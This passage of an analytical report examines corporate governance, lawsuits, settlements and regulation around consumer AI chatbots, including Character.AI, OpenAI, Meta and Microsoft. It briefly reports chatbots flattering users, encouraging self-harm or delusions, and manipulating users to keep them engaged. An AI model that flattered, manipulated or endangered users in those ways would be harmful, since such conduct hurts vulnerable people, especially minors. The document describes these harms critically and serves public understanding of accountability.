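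Two years later, another Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. After the first crash, directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. The judge let both kinds of claim proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing because shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf, so the passengers' families had to bring their own cases.

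Most oversight claims fail before trial. Shareholders need detailed evidence of what the board knew before they can use the court's powers to obtain documents, and in 2025 Delaware largely limited what they can request before that stage to formal board materials. Most boards can also produce minutes showing that they discussed the risk, which usually defeats the claim that they had no system for overseeing it. Courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable for a bad business decision that broke no law. In 2022, a judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. He accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the company, but found that the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law or acted in bad faith.

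Consumer AI safety could qualify as a central risk for some companies. Character.AI depends on companion chatbots roughly as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Meta could argue that AI characters are a small part of its business, but it would be harder to argue the same about children's safety. The SolarWinds case suggests that shareholders would also need to point to a legal rule that the company had broken, and such rules now exist. California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, and a New Mexico court has ordered Meta to keep minors out of romantic conversations with its chatbots. If Meta's directors received reports of violations and did nothing, a shareholder claim would resemble an earlier one that accused them of failing to make the company obey a privacy order. The parties settled that case in July 2025, on the second day of trial.

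OpenAI's directors would be harder to sue because their safety committee meets regularly and has delayed two models, which is good evidence of a working oversight system even if the committee has never discussed companionship. Shareholders would have to show that the directors received specific warnings about users and knowingly ignored them. A Delaware judge held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that the duty of oversight also covers senior executives within their own areas, so a head of product who suppressed such warnings could be liable too.

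SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), so none of this applies to it directly. New Space Economy reports that SpaceX's shareholders must take disputes to arbitration, with no jury or class action, and that the company restricts lawsuits against directors. An investor who thought Musk had ignored warnings about Grok would have very few ways to hold him accountable.

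### How much discretion an executive should have

There is a good case for letting one executive decide. A company that launches features every week can't wait for directors who meet every other month, and speed also protects users. OpenAI decided to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within three days of starting its release. If a committee had needed to approve that decision, people would have used the update for longer.

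One decision-maker is also easier to hold to account. OpenAI has never said who approved that update, and a rule requiring one named executive to sign every disputed launch would have identified that person. Founders who control the votes can also give up a quarter's growth to fix a safety problem without investors dismissing them. Zuckerberg, for example, could have approved parental controls in 2024 without fearing for his job.

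But accountability requires someone who can impose consequences. Everyone knows Musk was in charge of Grok, yet he has lost none of his authority. A dominant founder can also discourage people from ever raising objections with him, as Zuckerberg may have done at Meta. And where one person can override every safeguard, the company is protected from his mistakes only to the extent that he is willing to listen.

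A second opinion can also delay good features needlessly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive approves 50 disputed features a year and five of them cause serious harm. An independent committee catches three of the five and needlessly delays two harmless ones. The committee is worth having unless a needless delay does more than one and a half times as much damage as a harmful launch, which is unlikely if the harm includes deaths. A committee of the chief executive's friends might catch only one harmful launch every two years and still delay two good ones a year. It would be worth having only if a harmful launch did at least four times as much damage as a delay.

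The case for speed is much stronger when withdrawing a feature than when releasing one. A company could let any senior executive withdraw a feature immediately, but require a second signature from someone outside the chain of command to launch one over the risk team's objection. At a company like Meta or SpaceX, where the founder controls most of the votes, that person would also need protection from removal by the founder, similar to what the Federal Trade Commission required for Meta's privacy committee.

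## Features that companies delayed, restricted or withdrew

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Apple switched off its AI summaries of the news. Microsoft postponed a tool that recorded people's screens, and OpenAI shelved a plan for erotic chat. Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

### Microsoft's Recall

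Microsoft's Recall feature regularly takes screenshots and uses AI to make them searchable, so that users can find a slide or web page they saw last week. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a highlight of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due to go on sale on 18 June, and stressed that the screenshots would stay on the user's machine.

Microsoft wouldn't see the pictures Recall took, but a thief might. By the end of May the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had shown that Recall kept the text from its pictures in a plain database, which malware could copy once the owner had logged in. The database might hold private messages, medical searches and bank details. Britain's data protection regulator also took an interest, according to iMore's *Microsoft's controversial Recall AI feature delayed indefinitely*.

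According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), on 7 June the company turned Recall off by default, encrypted its database, and required users to prove they were present before searching it. Six days later it dropped Recall from the launch and said volunteer testers would get it first, "as we typically do", which suggests that the original plan had skipped a normal step. Microsoft's president was answering questions in Congress that day about the company's security failures, which may have added to the reasons for delay.

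The computers went on sale without Recall, which TechRadar's *Microsoft dumps Windows 11 Recall feature from Copilot+ PCs at launch* called their "killer AI feature". The delay hurt the launch commercially, as CRN Australia reported in *Microsoft Delays Controversial Recall Feature, Undercutting Copilot+ PC Launch*, but Microsoft could still sell the machines. The first testers received the redesigned version on 22 November, as Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) announced, and a general release followed in April 2025. An outsider had found the flaw in less than two weeks, so Microsoft could surely have found it before announcing the feature.

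### Apple's news summaries

Apple's summaries condensed a stack of phone notifications into a line or two. In December 2024, the feature turned a BBC alert into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering an insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) noted that it had also reduced a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". The false claims seemed to come from the news organisations.

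The BBC complained in mid-December. Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics reasonably thought this inadequate, since labeling a false headline doesn't correct it. About five weeks after the complaint, Apple told the BBC that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable".

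Apple kept summaries for other apps while it paused them for news. Silicon Republic reported that the planned changes included italic text, a warning about errors and an easier way to switch summaries off for a particular app. Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025, as an option with a warning. The pause probably cost Apple very little because, although it was using AI to promote its latest iPhones, the summaries were free and few people would choose a phone for them.

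### Character.AI and its teenage users

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Google was connected to Character.AI through a $2.7 billion deal weeks earlier, in which the founders and dozens of employees had rejoined Google (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Other families sued, several states began investigating, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed.

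Character.AI first tried to make its chats safer by filtering the characters available to teenagers, limiting romantic conversation and giving parents some information about their children's use. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, said the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of these measures, Creative Collaboration reported. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit to zero by 25 November.

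Character.AI said it made the change because regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to K-12 Dive. IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* reports that Garcia doubted the company had acted out of good corporate citizenship. The decision came a year after her lawsuit and 20 months after Sewell's death.

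The restriction applied to only one feature, although some headlines called it a ban on teenagers. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, pointed out that minors could still use other features, including a new one called Stories. The state released a less redacted version of its complaint in October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes alleged conversations from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, including one that called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. He couldn't reproduce the behaviour, which may mean that later safeguards work. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms.

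Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but its finances make it unlikely that caution caused the failure. According to a court declaration by Colin Adams, the current chief executive, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

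The published figures don't isolate the cost of ending teenagers' chats, but they can be used to estimate a rough limit. Anand said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users gave an age under 18, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. If minors had brought in a tenth of revenue at its peak, losing all of it would have cost $530,000 a month. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026. Minors' true share of users was probably higher because some lie about their age, but teenagers are also less likely to pay, and ending their chats saved computing costs.

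The restriction may end when the company is sold. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that it was voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On 2 December the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered more than $32 million for the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no under-18 accounts will transfer and that the buyer will maintain safety standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Excluding those accounts protects the children's data, but it doesn't stop the buyer from admitting new teenagers, and the accounts of teenagers who registered as adults would still transfer.

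### OpenAI's erotic chat

In 2020, OpenAI's employees argued about sexual chatbots, specifically Replika. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults starting that December. He defended the plan in a post, arguing that OpenAI wasn't the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

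OpenAI's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed "Adult Mode". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that one feared a "sexy suicide coach". The advisers worried about compulsive use and emotional dependence, which would remain dangers even if every user were an adult.

The age check wasn't ready either. It mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had some 100 million underage users a week, so as many as 12 million could have got through. OpenAI could have reduced that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then have turned away more adults or asked them for identification. That error rate is also a much firmer objection than a forecast about dependence, because anyone with the test results could check it.

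TechSpot reported that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was concentrating on other products. In *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, heise online, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that resistance from investors and staff was decisive and that the feature would have added little to the business. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of time tends to drop the project that causes the most trouble and earns the least.

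The advisers' opposition doesn't seem to have ended OpenAI's plans for the feature. After their warnings, the company postponed it but was still exploring it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content still applied.

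### What made the companies stop

| | Recall | Apple's news summaries | Teenage chat on Character.AI | Erotic chat in ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who raised the alarm | Outside security researchers | The BBC and other news organisations | Bereaved parents, then state officials | Advisers, staff and investors |
| From warning to action | About two weeks | About five weeks | A year from Garcia's lawsuit | Under six months from the announcement |
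| Had the feature launched? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the harm easy to demonstrate? | Yes | Yes | The conversations were, but their effect wasn't | The age-check errors were, but dependence wasn't |
| Was it central to revenue? | No, though it helped to sell PCs | No | Chat was, but probably not chat with minors | No |
| Was there a legal threat? | A regulator was interested | No obvious one | Many lawsuits and investigations | Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide |
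| What came back | A redesigned version | An optional version with a warning | Nothing so far | Nothing so far |

The clearest common factor is that no company gave up something most of its customers were paying for. Heise's account suggests that OpenAI directly compared the risk with the income. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the feature were its main product.

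Companies also acted faster when anyone could demonstrate the problem. A researcher could publish the steps for copying Recall's database, a reader could post a screenshot of a false headline, and any user could show GPT-4o's flattery. Garcia had her son's conversations, but she couldn't show what would have happened without them, and Character.AI could dispute the cause of his death throughout the case. Apple took five weeks to act on false headlines, while Character.AI took a year to act on allegations about a child's death. Unfortunately, this means that speed depends on how visible a harm is, not how serious it is.

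A company may keep a feature available even when its harm is public, easy to demonstrate and under investigation. The harm from Grok's sexualised images met all three conditions in January 2026, but xAI only restricted the tool. Downloads were rising at the time, and nobody could overrule Elon Musk.

Four cases are far too few to separate these causes, especially as several usually occur together. They are also a biased sample, because a feature that an engineer persuades her manager to delete from a proposal never leads to an announcement or a lawsuit.

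None of the four companies is known to have stopped because of an internal objection alone, but at least one other company, Google, has. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google executives had refused to release a chatbot built by Noam Shazeer and a colleague, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The refusal might never have become known if the two engineers hadn't left and founded Character.AI.

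### The cost of caution

Google's refusal kept one chatbot from the public for a while, but it may have helped create a less cautious competitor. After Character.AI's restriction, a teenager who wanted a companion could also leave and find another app in minutes. That app might well be worse. PolyBuzz, for example, gave manipulative farewells about twice as often as Character.AI in De Freitas and colleagues' test.

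If a rival app is twice as harmful per user as the one that bars a group of users, the ban reduces total harm only if fewer than half of those users switch to the rival. If the rival is four times as harmful, the limit is a quarter. No published study seems to show how many of Character.AI's teenagers switched or where they went, so nobody can say whether its restriction reduced total harm. Adults who want erotic chat can likewise go to Grok, which has looser limits than ChatGPT.

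The loss itself was painful for some teenagers. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes 13-year-old Olga Lopez as saying, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots". Another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Jones notes in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the *Wall Street Journal* had found similar anguish among young "power users". People who post about their grief aren't typical, and how strongly they feel it is also evidence of the dependence that worried the critics. But someone who loses her main source of comfort can be worse off for a time, even if she should never have relied on it.

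Character.AI could have measured this by randomly choosing which teenagers lost access first, then asking all of them a few weeks later about their sleep, their friends and any other apps they had started using.

Stopping a feature before launch usually harms users much less than withdrawing it later. Microsoft's customers waited ten months for Recall, an inconvenience to those who would have found it useful, and adults who wanted erotic chat in ChatGPT didn't get it, but nobody had to give up a companion they already loved. A company can release and then withdraw a flawed news summary feature with little harm to the people who liked it, whereas each month that a companion is on sale gives more people time to become attached to it. Review before launch is therefore more important for companions than for most software, and a company that has to withdraw one has reason to do so gradually and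 to help its users find other support.

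## What lawsuits and regulators change inside companies

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors a year after Megan Garcia sued it. Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters days before a trial in New Mexico and, as Fine Day Radio noted, the week before another in Los Angeles. Both companies changed a product before any jury had reached a verdict, though the timing doesn't prove that either acted because of the courts.

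Suppose a company is deciding whether its companion chatbot should message teenagers at night. Possible damages or penalties raise the expected cost of the launch. In the earlier invented example, that cost was too low to stop the company from launching the warmer chatbot. A lawsuit can also make internal documents public, so the product manager has to consider how her emails would look to a jury. A court can forbid the messages, and an auditor can check whether the company obeys. A law can also require the company to study the effect on teenagers before it sends the first message.

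Disclosure can discourage a company from researching harm, but it also gives outsiders their best evidence, such as the messages about romantic companions that New Mexico obtained from Meta. In November 2026, California filed a complaint that makes company culture an issue. This could give the state's lawyers a reason to request records of promotions and launch deadlines as well as test results.

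### Meta in court

Meta's cases in 2026 mainly concern social media, but they are the best available guide to what an AI company might face.

| Case | Result | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico, jury verdict, early 2026 | Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms | $375 million |
| Los Angeles, jury verdict, March | Meta and YouTube lost a case about addictive design | $6 million |
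| New Mexico, judge's order, August | Meta must help pay for young people's mental health care | $567 million |
| Most states and territories, settlement, August | Meta changes its platforms and admits no wrongdoing | Up to about $18 billion, including Texas |

The New Mexico jury reached its verdict after a six-week trial, according to Motley Rice, a plaintiffs' law firm. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that $420 million of the additional money is for treatment.

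Biedscheid ordered Meta to improve its detection of children under 13 and barred romantic chatbot conversations with minors. He declined to make Meta change its recommendation algorithms because he thought doing so might conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, a law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta said it would appeal.

The Los Angeles case was the first individual injury claim that Meta and YouTube lost, according to Politis' *Meta Settlement Ties Bigger Payout to Rivals' Cooperation*. The damages were trivial for companies of their size, but many other people have filed similar claims.

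The states' own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later. Some of its executives had grown concerned as YouTube and TikTok settled, according to anonymous sources in a *New York Times* report that Politis cites. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), Meta maintained that its actions had been reasonable and lawful. The judge approved the agreement the same day, making it enforceable in court.

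### The new limits and the gap for chatbots

Teenagers in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts, offer a non-personalised feed, and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

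That last target is easy to check, but it measures speed rather than accuracy. A moderator can meet it by wrongly dismissing a report in five minutes and miss it by taking seven hours to reach the right answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that moderators rewarded for speed will put less effort into accuracy, which is harder to measure.

The rules on age checks have a similar weakness. Within two years, Meta's own software must mistake no more than 5% of users aged 13 to 15, and 10% of those aged 16 and 17, for adults. (The age check that OpenAI built for erotic chat mistook about 12% of minors for adults.) But EFF (2026), a digital rights group, points out that the agreement doesn't limit how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers. Meta could meet its targets by treating many adults as teenagers until they appeal.

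Neither California's summary of the settlement nor Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a rule for chatbots or AI characters. The settlement also left out New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Its limits apply to Facebook and Instagram, so it's unclear whether they cover the separate Meta AI app.

They also exempt direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. If Meta counts conversations with its AI assistant as messages, a fifteen-year-old who can't watch Instagram videos at midnight could still talk to the assistant until morning. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, makes the broader criticism that Meta's practices have changed since the states sued in 2023, and that the company now uses AI throughout its advertising business.

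### The independent auditor

The states and Meta must agree on an outside auditor, so Meta can't appoint a sympathetic one on its own. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices from both parties. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says the auditor can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

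Swift (2026) reports that whistleblowers and others see the auditor as a key part of the settlement, and that New Mexico couldn't get one in its court order. An internal auditor at Meta works for the company, even with an independent reporting line, whereas the settlement's auditor can give six attorneys general information that a product team would prefer not to disclose.

Meta's history gives some reason to doubt outside audits. Under an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls every two years. Its report for the period ending in February 2017 found that the controls were working effectively. Yet Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The new auditor can read internal communications, which makes a similar failure less likely,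 provided that someone at Meta has written about the problem.

The right doesn't cover documents protected by attorney-client privilege. Jason Sattizahn and other former researchers have accused Meta of using lawyers to control research on children. If Meta routes more of that research through its legal department, the auditor may be able to see less of it.

The auditor will also leave long before most of Meta's obligations end. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, the audit engagement begins two months after the agreement takes effect and ends 120 days after the fifth final report. Most of the obligations last ten years, so the states will have to find violations themselves for roughly the second half of that period.

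Parents may not learn much from the audits either. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says there will be public summaries. Both can be right, but if a summary reported "progress on age checks" without an error rate, outsiders couldn't tell how well the checks worked.

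Individuals can't sue Meta for breaking the agreement, though they can still bring their own injury claims. ComplexDiscovery suggests their lawyers could ask for the records Meta creates for the auditor. This would make the audit more useful to injured families but also give Meta another reason to be careful about what it writes.

In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed three experts the day after the settlement was announced. One of them, Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called it a "Trojan horse". He thought it would lead to self-regulation, with no duty of care and, as far as he could see, no monitoring of internal data. He had spent only an hour with the agreement, and the auditor's access to raw data largely answers his point about monitoring. His point about a duty of care is stronger, because the auditor checks whether Meta follows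 a list of rules, and a harmful new feature that breaks none of them could pass every audit.

### Stricter rules if rivals join

About 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion, depends on what Meta's competitors do. If they accept similar restrictions, the daily limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram falls from two hours to one, and the night-time block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's announcement names YouTube and TikTok, each of which would also have to make matching payments. ComplexDiscovery reports that, under the agreement itself, Snapchat's owner, Snap, must also adopt the restrictions, as must any new service that becomes popular enough with teenagers. Only companies with annual profits above $10 billion have to match the payments.

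Under the agreement, Meta doesn't have to impose the one-hour limit until its main competitors have done the same. This condition addresses a company's fear of losing users if it acts before its rivals. Meta says that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) also points to the competitive disadvantage that Meta would otherwise face.

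The arrangement gives Meta's rivals little reason to join. TikTok would prefer to stay open at midnight and take in the teenagers Instagram has just turned away. The pressure has to come from the states, which now stand to gain $5.3 billion from Meta by suing TikTok and YouTube or persuading them to settle. EFF worries that this rewards states for spreading age checks and restrictions on teenagers across the internet, whether or not those measures work.

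Meta has publicly urged its rivals to join, although it will owe the equivalent of $530 million a year over the decade if they do. Either Meta thinks equal rules are worth at least that much, or it doubts that the conditions will be met and likes the publicity.

A similar clause could work for chatbots. Suppose OpenAI would lose 5% of its daily users if it alone made its chatbot less flattering, but only 1% if Google, Meta and xAI did the same. OpenAI could then safely promise to make the change once the others were bound to it. Choosing which rivals to list would be hard. Teenagers can't easily replace Instagram because their friends are on it, but they can find another AI companion in minutes, and a small app might stay below the threshold for years.

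### What the payments cost Meta

Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Hendrix that the settlement amount was "a rounding error for Meta". Meta (2026) reported a profit of $60.5 billion for 2025. The guaranteed part of the settlement, about $12.7 billion, averages $1.27 billion a year, which is 2.1% of that profit, or about eight days' worth. If the rivals join and Meta has to pay the full $18 billion, the annual cost rises to 3%, or eleven days' worth.

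It looked larger in the accounts, where Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion in a single quarter. Operating profit fell 37% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without the charge, operating profit would have risen 11%. Executives who have to explain a fall like that to investors may remember it for longer than one would expect from the loss of eight days' profit.

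For a launch decision, it matters more whether the payments depend on what the company does next. Meta owes the guaranteed $12.7 billion whether it designs its next AI character carefully or recklessly, so that money adds nothing to the cost of releasing the character. The settlement can affect the decision only if it changes what executives expect the next lawsuit to cost, or if a feature might break one of the agreed rules.

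Penalties that rise with the number of violations are a stronger deterrent. In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the jury had found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty was roughly $580 per violation. New Mexico has about two million people, yet the total is 41% of Meta's 2025 profit. A company that expected to pay that much would have to treat a misleading safety claim as a serious financial risk. Meta is confident of winning its appeal, and its shares were up 2% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to expect it to pay the full amount.

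AI companies may find it easier than Meta to pass such costs on. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) notes that tobacco companies paid for their 1998 settlement by raising prices, and that most social media platforms can't do this because they are free. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying subscribers. A bill the size of Meta's guaranteed payments would come to about $13 a year per subscriber, though OpenAI might lose some subscribers to cheaper rivals if it raised prices to cover it.

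### The states' case against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

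State consumer-protection laws generally prohibit deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, a state compares what a company told the public with what was true. It doesn't usually have to prove that the statement led to a particular person's death, as Adam Raine's family must do to hold OpenAI responsible for his. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for thirteen-year-olds while its own tests showed that it encouraged dieting in one in ten conversations, the state could build most of its case from the advertisement and the test results.

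This theory gives a company a reason to have its safety staff check its marketing, but the easiest way to comply may be to promise less. A company that removed the word "safe" from its website without changing the chatbot would be harder to sue for deception, but its users would be in just as much danger. Claims of unfairness matter because they can challenge the product's design. For these claims, states typically have to show that a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid.

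OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. If its protections are better than its rivals', that would help it argue that it took reasonable care. It wouldn't rebut a charge of deception, because a company can protect users better than its rivals do and still mislead people about its product.

A state that wants more than penalties is more likely to have to show that the company caused harm. In New Mexico, the jury awarded $375 million because Meta had misled consumers, but the judge ordered a further $567 million only after finding that the company had contributed to a mental health crisis. A state that wanted OpenAI to pay for treatment would probably need similar evidence about ChatGPT. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people's delusions the chatbot caused. OpenAI's A/B tests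 may contain the best evidence, and the states could ask a court to make the company hand over the results.

How the First Amendment applies to chatbots is also unresolved. It doesn't protect false advertising, so OpenAI would have more trouble using it against the deception claims than against an order to change what ChatGPT says. In Garcia's case, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but higher courts haven't settled the question. Section 230 may help OpenAI less than it helps Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. The New Mexico judge was nevertheless willing to ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors, though he refused to restrict the recommendation algorithms in the same case.

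### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Lawsuits usually begin after an injury. Several governments have also given companies duties that don't depend on one.

| Measure | What a company must do | How governments or users enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a protocol for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take breaks | Injured users can sue, and companies report annually from July 2027 |
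| Washington's chatbot law, passed in 2026 | Avoid manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged | State consumer-protection law, from January 2027 |
| FTC inquiry into AI companions, opened in September 2025 | Answer questions about testing, harm and income | The agency can compel answers, but the inquiry itself imposes no product changes |
| European Union's Digital Services Act | Assess risks every year and before releasing critical new features | Outside audits, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue |

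California's law changes some products, because a company can't offer a companion chatbot without a plan for suicidal users. Its other requirements do less to change products. Companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a high number may not mean that those users were safe. In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The law also requires break reminders for minors, but only every three hours. In OpenAI and MIT's month-long trial with adults, even the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes a day, so a similar reminder would rarely have appeared.

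Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stronger bill on the day he signed this one. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexually explicit conversation. Newsom feared that it could amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot can give a terrible answer if somebody tries for long enough. A workable version could set a maximum failure rate in realistic tests, which would put the burden of proof on the company without requiring perfection.

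Washington's law deals more directly with engagement. It covers behaviour like the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps. A product team that wanted to test such a reply on minors would have to explain to its lawyers why it was legal, even if the A/B test showed users stayed longer. It's too early for evidence that the law works.

The FTC sent its questions to Character.AI, OpenAI, xAI, Snap, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, and Meta's subsidiary Instagram. It asked, among other things, how they test for harm before and after release and how they make money from engagement. A company that does no such testing has to tell a federal agency so, which may be enough to make its executives start. Less than seven weeks later, Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats and cited regulators' questions as one reason, though it was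 also facing lawsuits. Public findings from the inquiry may take much longer. The FTC began a comparable study of social media in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

European law comes closest to making risk assessment part of a launch review. Very large platforms must assess a new feature before release if it is likely to have a critical impact on the risks they have identified. This duty clearly covers features built into a large social network, but it is less certain whether it covers a separate chatbot. The duty can also produce paperwork that has little to do with the product. For example, X filed three annual reports without ever mentioning Grok as a risk.

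The duty to assess risks before launch can change a product when a regulator enforces it. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the European Union.
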